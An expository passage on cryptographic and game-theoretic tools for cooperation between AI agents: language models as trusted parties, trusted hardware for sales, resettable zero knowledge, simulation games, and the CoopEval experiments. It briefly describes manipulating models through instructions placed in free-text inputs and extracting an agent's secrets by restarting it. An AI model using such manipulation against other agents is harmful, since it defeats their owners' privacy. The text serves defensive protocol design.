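DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any outcome the players could reach by sharing all their information, provided that each player's expected payoff is at least what the others could hold them to. Ordinarily, an agreement must also give nobody a reason to lie about their private information, but this condition is unnecessary here because the players can verify what others disclose. With more than two players, those who keep to the agreement still share information with each other to coordinate punishing anyone who breaks it.

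The theorem assumes that every device is visible to the others and certain to act as written. DiGiovanni and Clifton present it as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack these abilities. If Bob's facts were digital and someone trustworthy had certified them, he could prove his strength in zero knowledge without revealing his weak point. For facts about an army, inspectors would have to check them first.

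### A language model as the trusted party

Secure computation requires the players to write out the function they want to compute, and it takes more resources as that function gets larger. For large or loosely defined tasks, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as the trusted party.

The simplest example is the millionaires' problem, in which Ann and Bob want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt that asks which of two numbers is bigger, and rules that the inputs must be 32-bit integers and the output must be "first" or "second". The model must run in an environment that keeps no memory between runs, fixes what information can go in and out, and lets both of them verify the setup.

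The output rule limits each run to revealing at most one bit, even if the model misbehaves, though this could be the wrong bit, such as whether Bob has more than a million dollars. The input rule prevents Ann from slipping instructions to the model. However, cryptography already solves this problem efficiently. The proposal is meant for tasks such as judging whether two confidential research plans overlap, where the input has to be free text, which can contain instructions.

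| | Secure computation | Model in a constrained environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Any function the players can write out exactly | Anything they can describe in words |
| **Privacy depends on** | A hardness assumption or enough honest participants | The hardware, its maker, and the limits on inputs and outputs |
| **Correctness depends on** | The same assumptions | The model's ability and resistance to manipulation |

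Shumailov and colleagues accept that their guarantees are weaker. Nobody can prove that a model did a task correctly if the task can't be defined exactly. They also report that Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors can't keep data in their own memory confidential or guarantee that nothing remains after a run, so operators have to switch the power off and on. Full verification requires a public model, which lets an opponent search in private for inputs that mislead it.

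*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) makes a similar proposal, adding protection for sensitive inputs and more efficient checks by several verifiers.

An environment like this doesn't by itself solve the problem of a player who quits early. If Ann runs the machine, she may be able to disconnect it as soon as she has her own output. A neutral host removes this temptation, but the players then have to trust the host not to side with either of them.

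*NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies trusted hardware to selling an invention. Suppose Ann's invention is worth $100 to Bob. If she explains it before he pays, he can use it without paying, so she says nothing and they both miss out on a sale. If each sends an agent into a trusted execution environment, Ann's agent can explain the invention and Bob's can judge it. The environment releases the invention only if the agents agree on a price, so Ann can safely disclose everything.

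In the model, budget caps and minimum prices preserve most of the gains even when agents make mistakes. If Bob caps his agent's spending at $60, Ann's agent can't persuade it to pay $600. Hardware can fully secure an invention only up to a certain value. Above that value, disclosing part of the invention is still better than disclosing nothing.

The agents must also judge whether the environment is secure. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) studies how language-model agents respond to evidence about its security.

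### Agents that others can restart

In a security proof, an extractor recovers a secret by restoring a prover to an earlier state. A company that hosts Ann's agent can do the same in practice. Suppose the agent uses the square-root protocol to prove Ann's identity. The host saves the agent's state just after its first message, collects its reply to the challenge 0, restores the saved state and collects its reply to 1. The two replies reveal Ann's secret, so the host can impersonate her.

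Commitments have the same problem. Anyone who can copy an agent after it commits can run the copy until it opens the commitment, and so learn the committed value without breaking the cryptography.

Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced resettable zero knowledge in 2000 to protect provers that a verifier can restart, such as smart cards. Their approach makes two changes to an ordinary protocol:

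1. The verifier commits to all its questions before the prover sends anything.
2. The prover computes its random choices by applying a pseudorandom function, with a secret key, to the verifier's commitment.

If the verifier restarts the prover and sends the same commitment, it has to ask the same questions, and it gets the same answers. If it sends a different commitment, the prover's choices are effectively new. Restarting therefore gives the verifier no more than holding many separate conversations at once would. Full protocols need additional rounds to be secure against simultaneous conversations too.

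This conflicts with proofs of knowledge. Under the standard definition, an extractor only needs to run and rewind the prover, so a verifier who can restart the prover can run the extractor too. Boaz Barak and colleagues showed in 2001 that both properties can hold together if the definition lets the extractor use the prover's program code, which the verifier doesn't have.

These protocols protect an agent from others who can restart it but can't read its memory. Someone who can read its memory can copy the secret, so the agent also needs shielded hardware.

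Restarting an agent can also reveal information when no cryptography is involved. Suppose Ann's agent will sell for any price above a secret whole number of dollars between 1 and 100. If Bob can restart the negotiation, he can find the number in at most seven tries by halving the range each time. The environment proposed by Shumailov and colleagues forgets everything after each run to protect privacy, so the agent can't detect that it has had the same conversation before, and something outside the agent has to limit the number of runs.

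### Games in which one player can run the other

Restarting an agent can also help both sides. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate another and see what they will do.

Suppose Ann can trust Bob's agent or walk away. If she walks away, both get 0. If she trusts it and it cooperates, both get 1, and if it cheats, she loses 2 and Bob gains 2. The agent would cheat if she trusted it, so Ann walks away. Now suppose she can pay 0.1 to simulate the agent by running a copy first, then trust it only if the copy cooperates. In the equilibrium where Ann doesn't always walk away, she simulates the agent half the time and trusts it without simulating the other half. Bob then averages 1 whether his agent cooperates or cheats. The agent cooperates 95 percent of the time, and Ann averages 0.85.

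The agent can't cooperate all the time in equilibrium, because Ann would then stop paying to check.

In other games, simulation makes both players worse off. Suppose Ann and Bob each enjoy playing matching pennies enough to value a game at 50 cents, whoever wins. If Ann can simulate Bob's agent with little compute, she would win every time, so Bob refuses to play and neither gets the 50 cents of enjoyment.

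Simulation works only if the copy behaves like the original. The two can diverge because of the rounding differences that complicate proofs of inference, or because the agent draws fresh random numbers after Ann copies it. Ann also needs to know that the agent she tested is the one she is dealing with, which a proof of inference or attested hardware could show.

### Experiments with language models

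In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, all from 2025 or earlier, in four games where each player gains by not cooperating. They told each model to maximize its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions. In some versions, the models proposed mediators or contracts, voted on them, and then played under the winning proposal.

These mediators follow a published plan to make moves for the players who delegate to them. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone. Contracts are payments between players that depend on their moves. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

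| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with new partners each round | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each kind of mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium. For reputation, this result applies to the version that shows players the longest histories. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome the models will reach. GPT-4o, the oldest model, averaged only 0.24 with mediators. It sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts also transferred money between models. Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning, earned 1.14, which is more than the payoff from full cooperation, while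 Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was sometimes too generous, earned 0.56.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has agents negotiate their own contracts in a bargaining game and compares contracts written in formal language with those written in everyday language.

In *CoopEval*, the software that ran the games carried out the mediators' plans and the payments, so the models never had to check a proof or guard against a partner quitting halfway. There seem to be no experiments yet in which language-model agents replace the mediator with a secure computation of their own.
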